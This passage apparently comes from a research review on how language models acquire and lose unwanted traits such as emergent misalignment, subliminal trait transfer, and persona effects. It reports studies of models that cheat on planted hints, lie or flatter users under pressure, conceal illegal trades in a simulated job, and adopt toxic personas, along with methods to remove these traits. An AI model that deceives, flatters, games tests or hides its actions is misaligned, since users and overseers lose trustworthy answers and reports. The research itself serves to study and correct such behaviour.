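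The same method worked on emergent misalignment. In three datasets (insecure code, cheating on the stated criteria of a task, and the odd artistic tastes), training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers once the instruction was removed, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The meaning of the instruction mattered, since one that described subtle errors in the code worked and a very similar one that mentioned no errors did not. Similarly, "You are Bob" did not inoculate a model against Spanish until the researchers taught it that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. A matching test with a character who writes in capitals gave a weaker result.

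Together with the teaching control, these experiments show that an example has no fixed effect on a model's character. The same lines of code can make a model hostile or leave it mostly well behaved, depending on what the surrounding text implies about whoever wrote them. Listing the bad answers in the training data is therefore not enough to identify what caused a bad trait. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also studies this effect of context, specifically how the character that a training context evokes determines how far a learned behaviour spreads.

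Inoculation doesn't remove the trait, however. Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with other instructions, so they distinguish the method from unlearning. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models gave misaligned answers even under harmless instructions such as "You are a truthful assistant". The same instructions did not cause misaligned answers in the original GPT-4.1 or in a model trained on secure code. Inoculation thus resembles suppression, except that it happens while the model is learning. The developer cannot easily predict which contexts will bring the trait out.

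### Harmless facts that add up

In the cases so far, a careful reader could see that the code or the advice was flawed. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described a dataset in which every example is harmless on its own. It contains 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each question asks for the answer in an unusual format.

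Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on these examples mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. When a question used the unusual format, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They found nothing unusual when questions lacked the format.

Innocent facts can identify someone when combined. Suppose each fact is true of one particular person and of one in five other people, independently of the other facts. One fact multiplies the odds of that person relative to anyone else by five, and ten facts multiply them by 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. Each fact reveals little by itself, and removing any one hardly weakens the identification, as with the invented flattery documents. A filter that checks examples one at a time would have no grounds for rejecting any of the 90.

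The same group got a milder result when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 now-obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. The model began to answer unrelated questions like someone from the nineteenth century, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). A person who looked at the whole dataset, whether of biographical facts or bird names, might still notice the pattern.

### Traits in strings of numbers

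In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, there is no pattern for a reader to notice. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) sets out the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to have some trait, such as a love of cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and a filter removes any answer that refers to the trait.
3. A second copy of the same original model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these answers without seeing the instruction.
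4. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

After training, the student names the teacher's favorite animal more often than it did before. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) describes students that acquired violent tendencies from data with no reference to violence.

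Cloud and colleagues found that the trait transfers only if the teacher and student start from the same model. This suggests that the numbers contain faint statistical traces of how that model represents the trait. Training on them moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, but does not have this effect on a different network. This explanation also fits the experiments of Lee and colleagues, in which a student with newly initialized weights learned what its teacher's outputs showed, but little of what remained only in the teacher's weights.

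The effect may be narrower than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. But many developers use LoRA, so the effect could matter in practice even if it doesn't occur when all the weights are trained.

Perfect data deletion would work here, because a student retrained without the number lists would not have the trait. But the developer would have difficulty knowing that the lists caused the trait, since nothing in their content would make anyone suspect them. A record of which model wrote the lists would help more than reading them.

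### When harmless data completes the cause

Clarke and colleagues found that even a complete set of suspicious examples can look safe when tested alone. They trained a student model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 number lists from a teacher model that was told to answer in German. The requests for these lists all contained the same incidental user's name. The student never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists from requests without that name to the training data, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise.

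Longer training on the 5,000 lists did not produce the effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when all the examples share the same task and name, the model associates the teacher's habit with the task, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The ordinary lists involve the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation, and names do come up in conversation.

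They found similar results with the old bird names and, to a lesser degree, with misalignment. Training on examples of a model cheating on tasks, paired with an inoculating instruction, left the rate of misalignment under that instruction at about its original 7%. Mixing in well-behaved answers raised it to about 16%. These are small experiments on small models, and in one larger run a second model learned German without any ordinary lists.

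The result makes it harder to say which examples are responsible for a trait. Deleting the 5,000 lists would stop the model from using German, but so would deleting the 100,000 ordinary ones, which nobody would call bad data. The influence of a group of examples depends on the rest of the training set. An audit that tests each batch separately could pass both and miss their combined effect.

### Scoring examples for a trait

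If reading the data is unreliable, developers can instead look at how examples act on the model. One tool for this is the persona vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, explain how the 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors uses them to score training data:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

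Here x is the request in a training example, y is the answer in the data, and y′ is the answer the model would give before training. The term a(x, y) is a list of numbers representing the model's activity at one layer as it processes a request and an answer. The dot means multiplying this list by the persona vector v, entry by entry, and adding the results. The sum measures how far the activity points towards the trait.

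For an invented model with two activations, let v be (0.6, 0.8). If the training answer gives (5, 10) and the model's own answer gives (5, 5), the difference is (0, 5) and the score is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the example would push the model towards the trait. An answer that resembles what the model already says scores near zero, even if it is flattering, because the model has little to learn from it.

This score took 142 seconds to compute on 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. Leaving out the model's own answer cut the time to 57 seconds. Kowal and colleagues also developed a slower method that estimates each example's influence on the persona vector itself. They tested all of these methods on four datasets in which half of the examples were faulty. Removing the highest-scoring examples before training substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every case, and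 the slower method worked best.

That was an easier problem than most developers face, since half of each dataset was harmless. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked what happens when every example is bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, which produced misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each choice:

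| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most estimated influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least estimated influence | almost 55% |

The estimates clearly measure something real, but removing the worst fifth of the data left most of the misalignment in place. In another test, a model trained on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, was slightly more misaligned than one trained on the full set. This resembles the invented corpus in which 50 of 1,000 documents teach flattery as well as all of them do. When a small random sample is enough to teach a trait, removing a short list of examples won't eliminate it, however the examples are ranked.

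A ranking of examples by influence also doesn't carry over reliably from one model to another. Paulo and colleagues found correlations between 0.75 and 0.85 for influence scores from repeated runs of the same model, but for two of the three kinds of advice they studied, the correlation between different models' scores was sometimes negative. How bad an example looks is also an imperfect guide to its influence. In a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, a safety classifier told the two apart almost perfectly and influence estimates did noticeably worse, yet filtering by influence worked at least as well as filtering with the classifier. Paulo and colleagues could not find the property that makes an example influential, though overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher.

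All these methods score each example separately. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show how different kinds of examples interact, so it might well miss the ordinary number lists that completed the German habit.

### Where the bad character comes from

A few hundred pieces of career advice contain too little information to teach a model how a malicious character talks about Nazis or world domination, so the model must have learned that earlier. OpenAI researchers suggest that a model learns to portray a range of characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning on faulty data strengthens a bad one.

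In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace that character to its sources. They identified patterns of internal activity that can make a model misaligned, then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated those patterns. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces on politics.

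Fine-tuning on lightly cleaned versions of such pages produced little misalignment, at most 4.6%, and often made the models incoherent. Training Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages gave a misalignment rate of 10.4%. Random web pages treated the same way gave 4.0%. So the content of the pages mattered, but only when it was presented as an assistant's replies.

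Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant. If so, a short dataset can have a large effect because it only has to select a character the model already contains. The evidence that these pages taught the character is indirect. A page can activate a pattern without having created it, and the researchers did not have the models' training data. Testing this directly would have required pretraining a model without such pages, which they could not afford.

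### Documents about AI in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a pretraining experiment on a related question in *Alignment Pretraining*. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that later acts as an AI assistant might take its behaviour from these descriptions.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other non-human minds. The filter flagged about 9% of the documents, which they replaced with other text from the corpus. They trained two other models on the ordinary web text plus documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of these documents, AI systems in difficult situations choose the harmful action, and in the other they choose the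 right one and explain why.

The test described situations involving matters such as shutdown or deception and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The added documents covered the situations in some of the questions but not in others. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

| Pretraining data | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
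| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better evidence, because thousands of documents had described each situation in the middle column. In both columns, adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than removing the discussion of AI did. Doing both worked about as well as only adding the examples.

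A random choice between two actions would be misaligned half the time. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, so on average it had only a weak preference for behaving well. Filtering the training data strengthened that preference somewhat, but it is hard to tell which of the removed documents mattered, because the filter removed favourable and neutral writing about AI as well as unfavourable writing.

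The differences persisted after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The documents also worked when they appeared only in the last 1% of training, so a developer could train an existing model on them. They lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points.

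However, after the same later training, the model first trained on text about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, as other researchers have found with toxic text. If so, filtering out stories about dangerous AI could be counterproductive.

In their test, however, models only choose between two described actions. This is much simpler than acting over many steps with real tools, which models of this size cannot do well. The researchers trained each kind of model only once. The good examples also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment in later fine-tuning.

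### When removing data is enough

A model that never learned virology cannot answer questions about it, which is a good result for a developer worried about misuse. But a model can't lack values in the same way. If it has read nothing about AI assistants, it will still do something when a user asks it to act as one, probably drawing on what it knows of people and fictional characters. The filtered model in Tice and colleagues' experiment still chose the misaligned action in 22% to 31% of cases. The retraining reference for a bad trait can therefore also be a model that nobody wants.

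Removing data is enough when the trait came from an identifiable batch and the model behaved acceptably without it. For example, if the trait came from fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, a developer can return to the model as it was before the fine-tuning and leave the dataset out. The same applies to number lists from an unsuitable teacher model, if the developer recorded where they came from. In both cases the developer should remove the whole batch, since a few hundred remaining examples may be enough to teach the trait again.

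If the developer needs the batch because its code or answers also teach something useful, changing the instruction can limit what the model learns from it, but the model may still show the trait when a trigger is present. If the model's behaviour without the batch isn't good enough, removing the batch cannot help, and the developer has to add examples of the behaviour they want.

Additional data has to cover the contexts where the trait could appear. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. But when told to format its answers like program text, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The helpful conversations had taught the model to behave well in conversation, but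 the insecure code still determined how it behaved when a request looked like code.

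## Can an unwanted tendency be removed while the knowledge stays?

Sometimes a developer wants a model to keep its knowledge but stop misusing it. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) gives the example of QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model has learned that Concorde was assembled in Filton. But when instructed to please a user who believes otherwise, it states the truth in its reasoning and then confirms the user's mistake. The developer needs to remove the link between a context (a user to please) and a behaviour (agreeing with something false). Deleting the fact would make the problem worse, because the model needs it to answer honestly.

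A link of this kind has a convenient reference. To judge whether knowledge has gone, a developer needs a model that never learned it, which someone has to train. For a link, the original model in a neutral context can serve instead:

new model's answers under pressure = original model's answers without pressure

The developer can collect the answers on the right-hand side in an afternoon. But the standard covers only outputs, so a model could meet it even if the link remained in its weights, as Korean did in Lee and colleagues' student model with bilingual weights.

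Methods built to remove knowledge don't work well on unwanted tendencies. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, adapted RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they used the same objective against toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. A second objective, designed for toxicity, lowered it by 6–24%. They trained a simple classifier at each of several layers to recognise toxic text, then trained the model so that its activity on toxic text no longer pointed in the classifiers' directions. These directions differed considerably between layers, so an edit at a single layer would have missed most of them. Even the second objective had a modest effect. A score combining low toxicity with retained general knowledge rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for one model and by 0.02 or 0.03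 for the other three.

### Unlearning bad examples or teaching good ones

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared the main options directly. They used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a fault so that researchers can study it. The first organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. Most of its 2,000 training examples paired a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had named option E, with a wrong answer that followed the hint. He and colleagues measured the exploit rate, the share of questions that a model answers correctly without a hint but answers with the hinted wrong option when given one.

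They then tried to undo the cheating in three standard ways:

- Gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning, raises the model's error on the examples that taught it to cheat and lowers its error on examples without hints.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on 1,000 new questions that contain hints, each with sound reasoning and the right answer.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write several answers to each question and strengthens those that earn a higher reward. The right answer earns +1 and the planted one −1.

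| | Exploit rate, GPT-OSS-20B | Correct despite a hint, GPT-OSS-20B | Exploit rate, Qwen3-4B | Correct despite a hint, Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |

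Gradient ascent gave Qwen3-4B the lowest exploit rate of any method, but only because the model hardly ever answered a hinted question correctly afterwards. This is the missing targets problem again, since the method pushes the model away from the cheating answers without teaching it what to do instead when it sees a hint. Supervised fine-tuning teaches that missing behaviour. Reinforcement learning failed on the smaller model because nearly all of its answers were bad, which left few good ones to strengthen. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning fixed the cheating but reduced accuracy somewhat.

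The original models already followed hints fairly often, so a GPT-OSS-20B model retrained without the cheating examples should still have an exploit rate of about 26%. Fine-tuning lowered the rate to 5.9%, well below what perfect data deletion would achieve. That is good for a developer who wants less cheating, but the model got there by learning something new rather than by losing what the cheating examples had taught it.

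### Practising recovery from a bad start

He and colleagues' own method, PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning), starts from an earlier finding that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Once a model has learned to begin well, it almost never produces a bad beginning in training, so it gets no practice at recovering from one. PEARL supplies the bad beginnings:

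1. The researchers collect answers in which the organism misbehaves.
2. They cut these answers off at random points and give the model a question together with one of the unfinished answers.
3. The model writes several continuations. It also writes several answers to the same question from scratch.
4. A grader scores only what the model has just written, and training strengthens the better continuations.

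The comparison in step 4 takes place within each group of continuations that share a starting point:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is a continuation's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If one of four continuations recovers and earns +1 while the other three earn −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The recovery gets an advantage of about 1.7, and the others get about −0.6 each. If all four earn the same reward, the group provides no training signal and the program drops it. Because each group has its own mean, the many easy successes from clean starts don't outweigh the few recoveries.

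PEARL lowered the exploit rate to 2.0% on GPT-OSS-20B and 1.6% on Qwen3-4B, and it had higher accuracy on hinted questions than any other method tested.

The second organism was GPT-OSS-20B trained on insecure code, which made it misaligned in general conversation. This organism had no hint to train against, so He and colleagues used 500 general safety examples written by a Claude Opus model. Supervised fine-tuning on these cut misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.83%. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the rate to 3.15%, and adding PEARL instead lowered it to 1.02%. The same model provided the reward and graded the final test, so PEARL might have trained the organism to give answers that this grader scores well, but PEARL also had the lowest rate under three other graders.

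The gap between the methods grew when He and colleagues trained the repaired models on insecure code again. After 18,000 examples, the rate was 14.82% for supervised fine-tuning, 6.28% for ordinary reinforcement learning and still below 2% for PEARL. Part of that advantage comes from PEARL sampling more answers. When ordinary reinforcement learning sampled as many, and neither method began with supervised fine-tuning, the rates after 18,000 examples were 1.50% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.12% for PEARL.

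The cheating came back more readily with further training. After 2,000 more examples of following hints, GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 21.8% when previously treated with PEARL and about 35% when treated with the other methods. On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning was more resistant than PEARL to the same number of examples, perhaps because its training examples targeted the hint directly.

Alongside the repaired models, He and colleagues trained what appears to be the original GPT-OSS-20B on the same insecure code. By one of the other graders' scores, its misaligned answers rose from about 1% to 30%, while the PEARL model's stayed at 0.5%. The PEARL model therefore picked up the tendency far more slowly than a model that had never acquired it. A slow return usually suggests removal, but removal alone would make the PEARL model only as slow as the original. PEARL must therefore have added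 resistance, and the test can't show whether it also erased anything.

### Stopping lies without making the model ignore its instructions

Tang and Khanna tried to remove deception, which they define as asserting something the model does not itself hold true. They built what they call a contrastive forget set. Each item contains one question in two contexts, one that pressures the model to lie and one that doesn't, along with the model's own answer in each. An item qualifies only if the model answers correctly in the neutral context and falsely under pressure. Most of the items concern flattery, where an instruction makes agreement the goal and the user states a false belief. The rest come from MASK, a test in which the model plays a role that gives it a reason to misstate a fact. QwQ-32B yielded 2,760 items, and a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 yielded 1,359. The items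 didn't need to be labeled by hand, and each model's forget set contains lies that model actually told.

They first tried NPO on the deceptive answers. Like gradient ascent, it doesn't specify what the model should say instead. The DeepSeek model still lied under pressure in a quarter of cases. QwQ mostly stopped stating the falsehood but kept the flattering tone, telling users that their wrong guess was very close.

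The obvious remedy is to supply the replacement by training the model to give its own neutral answer under pressure. For each item, this minimises

distillation loss = −log P(neutral reasoning and answer | question under pressure)

where P is the probability that the model being trained gives to the text. It removed nearly all the lies. However, the model had written the neutral reasoning without seeing the instruction that created the pressure, so the training also taught it to reason as if instructions weren't there. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. A model told to help keep a surprise party secret would list the party among the possibilities. Told never to use commas, QwQ obeyed 20% of the time, down from 100%. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same, because those tests contain no such instructions, so a developer who checked only them would have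 seen nothing wrong.

Their solution is PACT (pressure-aware counterfactual training), which changes the distillation target and adds a retain set:

PACT loss = −log P(acknowledgement, neutral reasoning and answer | question under pressure) − λ log P(original response | harmless instruction)

The acknowledgement is a sentence or two, placed before the reasoning, that notes the instruction and the user's claim and resolves to answer on the merits. The second term preserves the model's original responses to legitimate instructions, such as formatting rules, roles to play and secrets to keep. Its weight λ is 1. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the DeepSeek model and the second for QwQ:

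| | Lies under pressure | Secrets kept, out of 30 | Harmless instructions followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 50.4%, 66.6% | 28, 27 | 82.4%, 94.2% |
| NPO | 25.0%, 2.5% | 25, 18 | 82.6%, 96.6% |
| Distillation | 2.5%, 0.7% | 2, 2 | 54.8%, 74.8% |
| PACT | 2.5%, 1.0% | 25, 28 | 81.4%, 93.6% |

Both parts of PACT were necessary. With the acknowledgement alone, the models noticed the pressure but kept only 6 and 9 secrets. With the retain set alone, they kept their secrets but mostly stopped mentioning the user in their reasoning, which matters to anyone monitoring that reasoning for signs of deception.

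The PACT models kept the knowledge and gave correct answers under pressure about as often as in neutral contexts. The DeepSeek model scored 49.2% in both, and QwQ scored 73.1% under pressure and 73.4% in neutral contexts. Before training, pressure had cut those figures to 6.7% and 4.9%. These results, on questions that were not in the training data, come close to meeting the standard at the start of this section.

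The change also extended beyond the contexts in the forget set, as Triantafillou and colleagues require of disposition removal. Tang and Khanna tested this on the distilled models, which learn the same answers as PACT's models. Without any instruction to please users, QwQ had given in to their mistakes 8.8% of the time, and this fell to zero. In roles that gave it a reason to lie about facts, its rate of lying fell from 44% to 21%. In a simulated trading job, the models made fewer illegal trades but concealed the ones they made as often as before.

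PACT also changed a related behaviour. When the models couldn't answer a question and the user suggested the correct answer, they agreed about four times in five before PACT and about one time in four after it. They had no way to distinguish these suggestions from false ones, which they often accepted before PACT and almost never accepted after it. Some users would consider this change a gain in honesty, and others would prefer a model that accepts their suggestions a little more often.

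### Changing the character behind the answers

A developer could also try to change the character that produces many bad answers. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked for this character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which splits internal activity into recognisable features. The researchers took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after training on faulty answers, and added each one to the original model. Ten had strong effects. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Several of the others concern sarcasm and satire.

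The toxic feature can also serve as a warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was faulty, while the model still passed every question on the misalignment test.

After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, further training on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The researchers suggest that training in the original subject comes closer to reversing what the model learned, while training in another subject mainly stops the learned behaviour from spreading. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

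By the logic of the relearning tests, such a fast repair means the helpful character must have been in the weights all along, even while the model was praising dictators. Switching back to it doesn't require the model to lose the bad character, and nothing in 120 examples of tidy code would make it do so.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to make a bad character hard to reach even for someone who asks for it. They count a persona p as inaccessible, to within a tolerance ε, if

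expected expression of p ≤ ε, for every instruction that requests p and every question that gives it an opening

Expression is scored from 0 to 1. The model may still describe rudeness but shouldn't be able to act it out. This aim is stricter than changing a default because it removes a capability as well as a tendency, so a novelist who wants dialogue for a rude character would also lose the model's help.

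The experiments covered five personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil). In one trial on Llama-3.1-8B, brief training with NPO left the model able to reproduce much less of the original rude answers, with the measure falling from 0.219 to 0.042. But the score for forgetting the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100, because the model was still rude in other ways. Gradient ascent scored 73.7 on forgetting, but it garbled the model's output so badly that the judge could assess only 19 of 250 answers.

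Their own method, PACE, has the model answer the same questions in the unwanted persona and in a desirable one, such as rude and respectful. The average difference in internal activity gives a persona direction. Training then changes the model's state just before it starts to answer, using two terms:

erasure loss = max(0, s_target − s_counterpart + m)

anchor loss = 1 − cosine similarity to the counterpart's state, leaving out the persona direction

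Here s measures how far the state points along the persona direction, and m is a safety margin. If m is 1, a request for rudeness gives s = 5, and the matching request for respect gives s = 2, the erasure loss is 4. The loss reaches zero once s for the rudeness request has fallen to 1. The anchor keeps the rest of the state close to a state from which the model can write a sensible answer.

On Llama-3.1-8B, PACE raised the forgetting score to 93.6 for hallucination and to 100 for sycophancy, impoliteness and apathy, with coherent answers in most cases. Average scores on general tests fell from 68.7 to between 63.8 and 65.8. With fuller training, NPO did as well on sycophancy and apathy but failed on hallucination. When another model rewrote the requests up to five times to bring the persona out, PACE's score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination, while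 impoliteness stayed at 100. Li and colleagues changed the requests in these robustness tests but not the weights, so the results don't show how the models would respond to retraining.

### Effects on neighbouring behaviours

Tendencies can be tangled together, as abilities can. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025), researchers tried to stop models from refusing requests in one area while leaving their other refusals in place. A company might want this for a medical chatbot or a tool for security professionals. They collected a model's refusals in the chosen area and used NPO to train it away from them. These are the results for Mistral-7B, in share of requests refused:

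| Requests about | Before | After unlearning cybersecurity refusals | After unlearning safety refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% |

The cybersecurity change had fairly little effect outside its own area, except on safety. The safety change spread to almost every other area, and it did about as much damage in bias and cybersecurity as in safety itself. General knowledge hardly changed in either case. Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers had much the same side effects, so the problem isn't unique to unlearning.

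Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only whether models refused. A model that answers more questions about religion and bias may not have become malicious in the way that the models trained on insecure code did. Before the unlearning, they compared how the model represented each area internally and found that cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety, while safety overlapped with all the other areas. This overlap matches the pattern of damage and could help a developer predict it. Adding refusal examples from the other areas to the training only partly repaired the damage. Refusals of cybersecurity requests recovered fully, but refusals on bias reached only 56.5%.

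Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, more cleanly separated two behaviours that they had linked themselves. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character with two traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a cheerful rubber duck and urges people to give up their friends. The documents alone didn't make the models do either. But when the researchers then trained a model only to explain science like a rubber duck, it also began telling users to drop their friends. A model that had not read the documents learned only the style. Across three characters and two models, the untrained trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers.

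These links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style then made the model recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both ducks and whisky. Anyone searching the data for the source of the whisky recommendations would have to connect two sets of documents through a third behaviour.

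To break the link, Hahm and colleagues used NPO on 1,000 examples of the unwanted trait before the later fine-tuning. The models still learned the wanted trait, and the unwanted one appeared in none of their answers. The separation is impressive, but the test had only ten questions for each trait, and the traits had nothing in common except a fictional character. Refusing to help with a cyberattack and refusing to help with a bomb are far more alike. The method also requires knowing which trait to remove before it appears, so they present it as a proof of principle.

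### Is the tendency gone or only suppressed?

Tendencies look easier to change than knowledge, judging by the number of examples required. A few hundred answers can turn a hostile model into a polite one, and training on 500 forget items nearly eliminated lying in two large models. There is a structural reason to expect this. Atil and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant mostly preserves the places where it stores facts but substantially changes the internal directions that govern refusal. Assistant training routinely adjusts tendencies, and developers are using the same tools to remove unwanted ones.

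Most of the evidence suggests that these tools suppress unwanted tendencies rather than remove them. Atil and colleagues also describe earlier work on toxicity, which found that preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left the components that promote toxic language almost intact. Many small changes elsewhere in the model had steered its activity around them.

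Tang and Khanna found something similar when they retrained their models to lie. After PACT, ten training steps on deceptive answers raised the share of questions on which an automatic check flagged a lie from 2.9% to 59.3% for QwQ, and from 6.8% to 78.6% for the DeepSeek model. Training on deceptive answers to questions outside the original forget set had about the same effect. When the original models received the same ten steps, they began to lie on 44% and 31% of the questions on which they had not lied before. The comparison is imperfect because the original models already lied fairly often on other questions, but it suggests that the treated models were recovering an old habit more than learning a new one. Measurements inside the treated models also support this. The models still detected the pressure, and PACT had added a counteracting shift in the late layers, which a few training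 steps could cancel.

A version of distillation that simulates such retraining in advance kept the rate of lying to 4.0% and 10.7% after ten retraining steps. It stopped working on QwQ after 25 steps, and it made context blindness worse.

Complete removal may be the wrong goal for a tendency such as lying. Restoring lost knowledge of virology takes data on the subject. But a model that has lost the habit of lying still knows the truth, understands what the user wants to hear and can follow instructions, which is all it needs to lie. Any developer wants to keep these abilities. Someone with access to the weights could therefore teach even a model that had never lied to do so with modest effort, as the result for the original models indicates. For open models, lasting change to a tendency is therefore harder to achieve than lasting ignorance of a subject, even though changing the tendency initially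 takes far less work.

A more useful test is whether the improvement survives ordinary use and further training, and results on this test are better. Tang and Khanna trained their distilled models for 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, and the models' rate of lying stayed about as low as before. He et al. trained their repaired models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems. Misalignment from insecure code did not return, but the exploit rate of the cheating GPT-OSS-20B rose to 11.1% after supervised fine-tuning and to 4.1% after PEARL.

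Ordinary use includes contexts that nobody thought to test. Dubiński et al. trained GPT-4o models that had become misaligned through insecure code on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to the usual questions almost disappeared. When the questions came with an instruction to format the answer like code, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%, and nearly all the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format. He et al. judged the insecure-code model on general conversation, so PEARL's low rates don't show what the model would do when a request looks like the code that first misaligned it.
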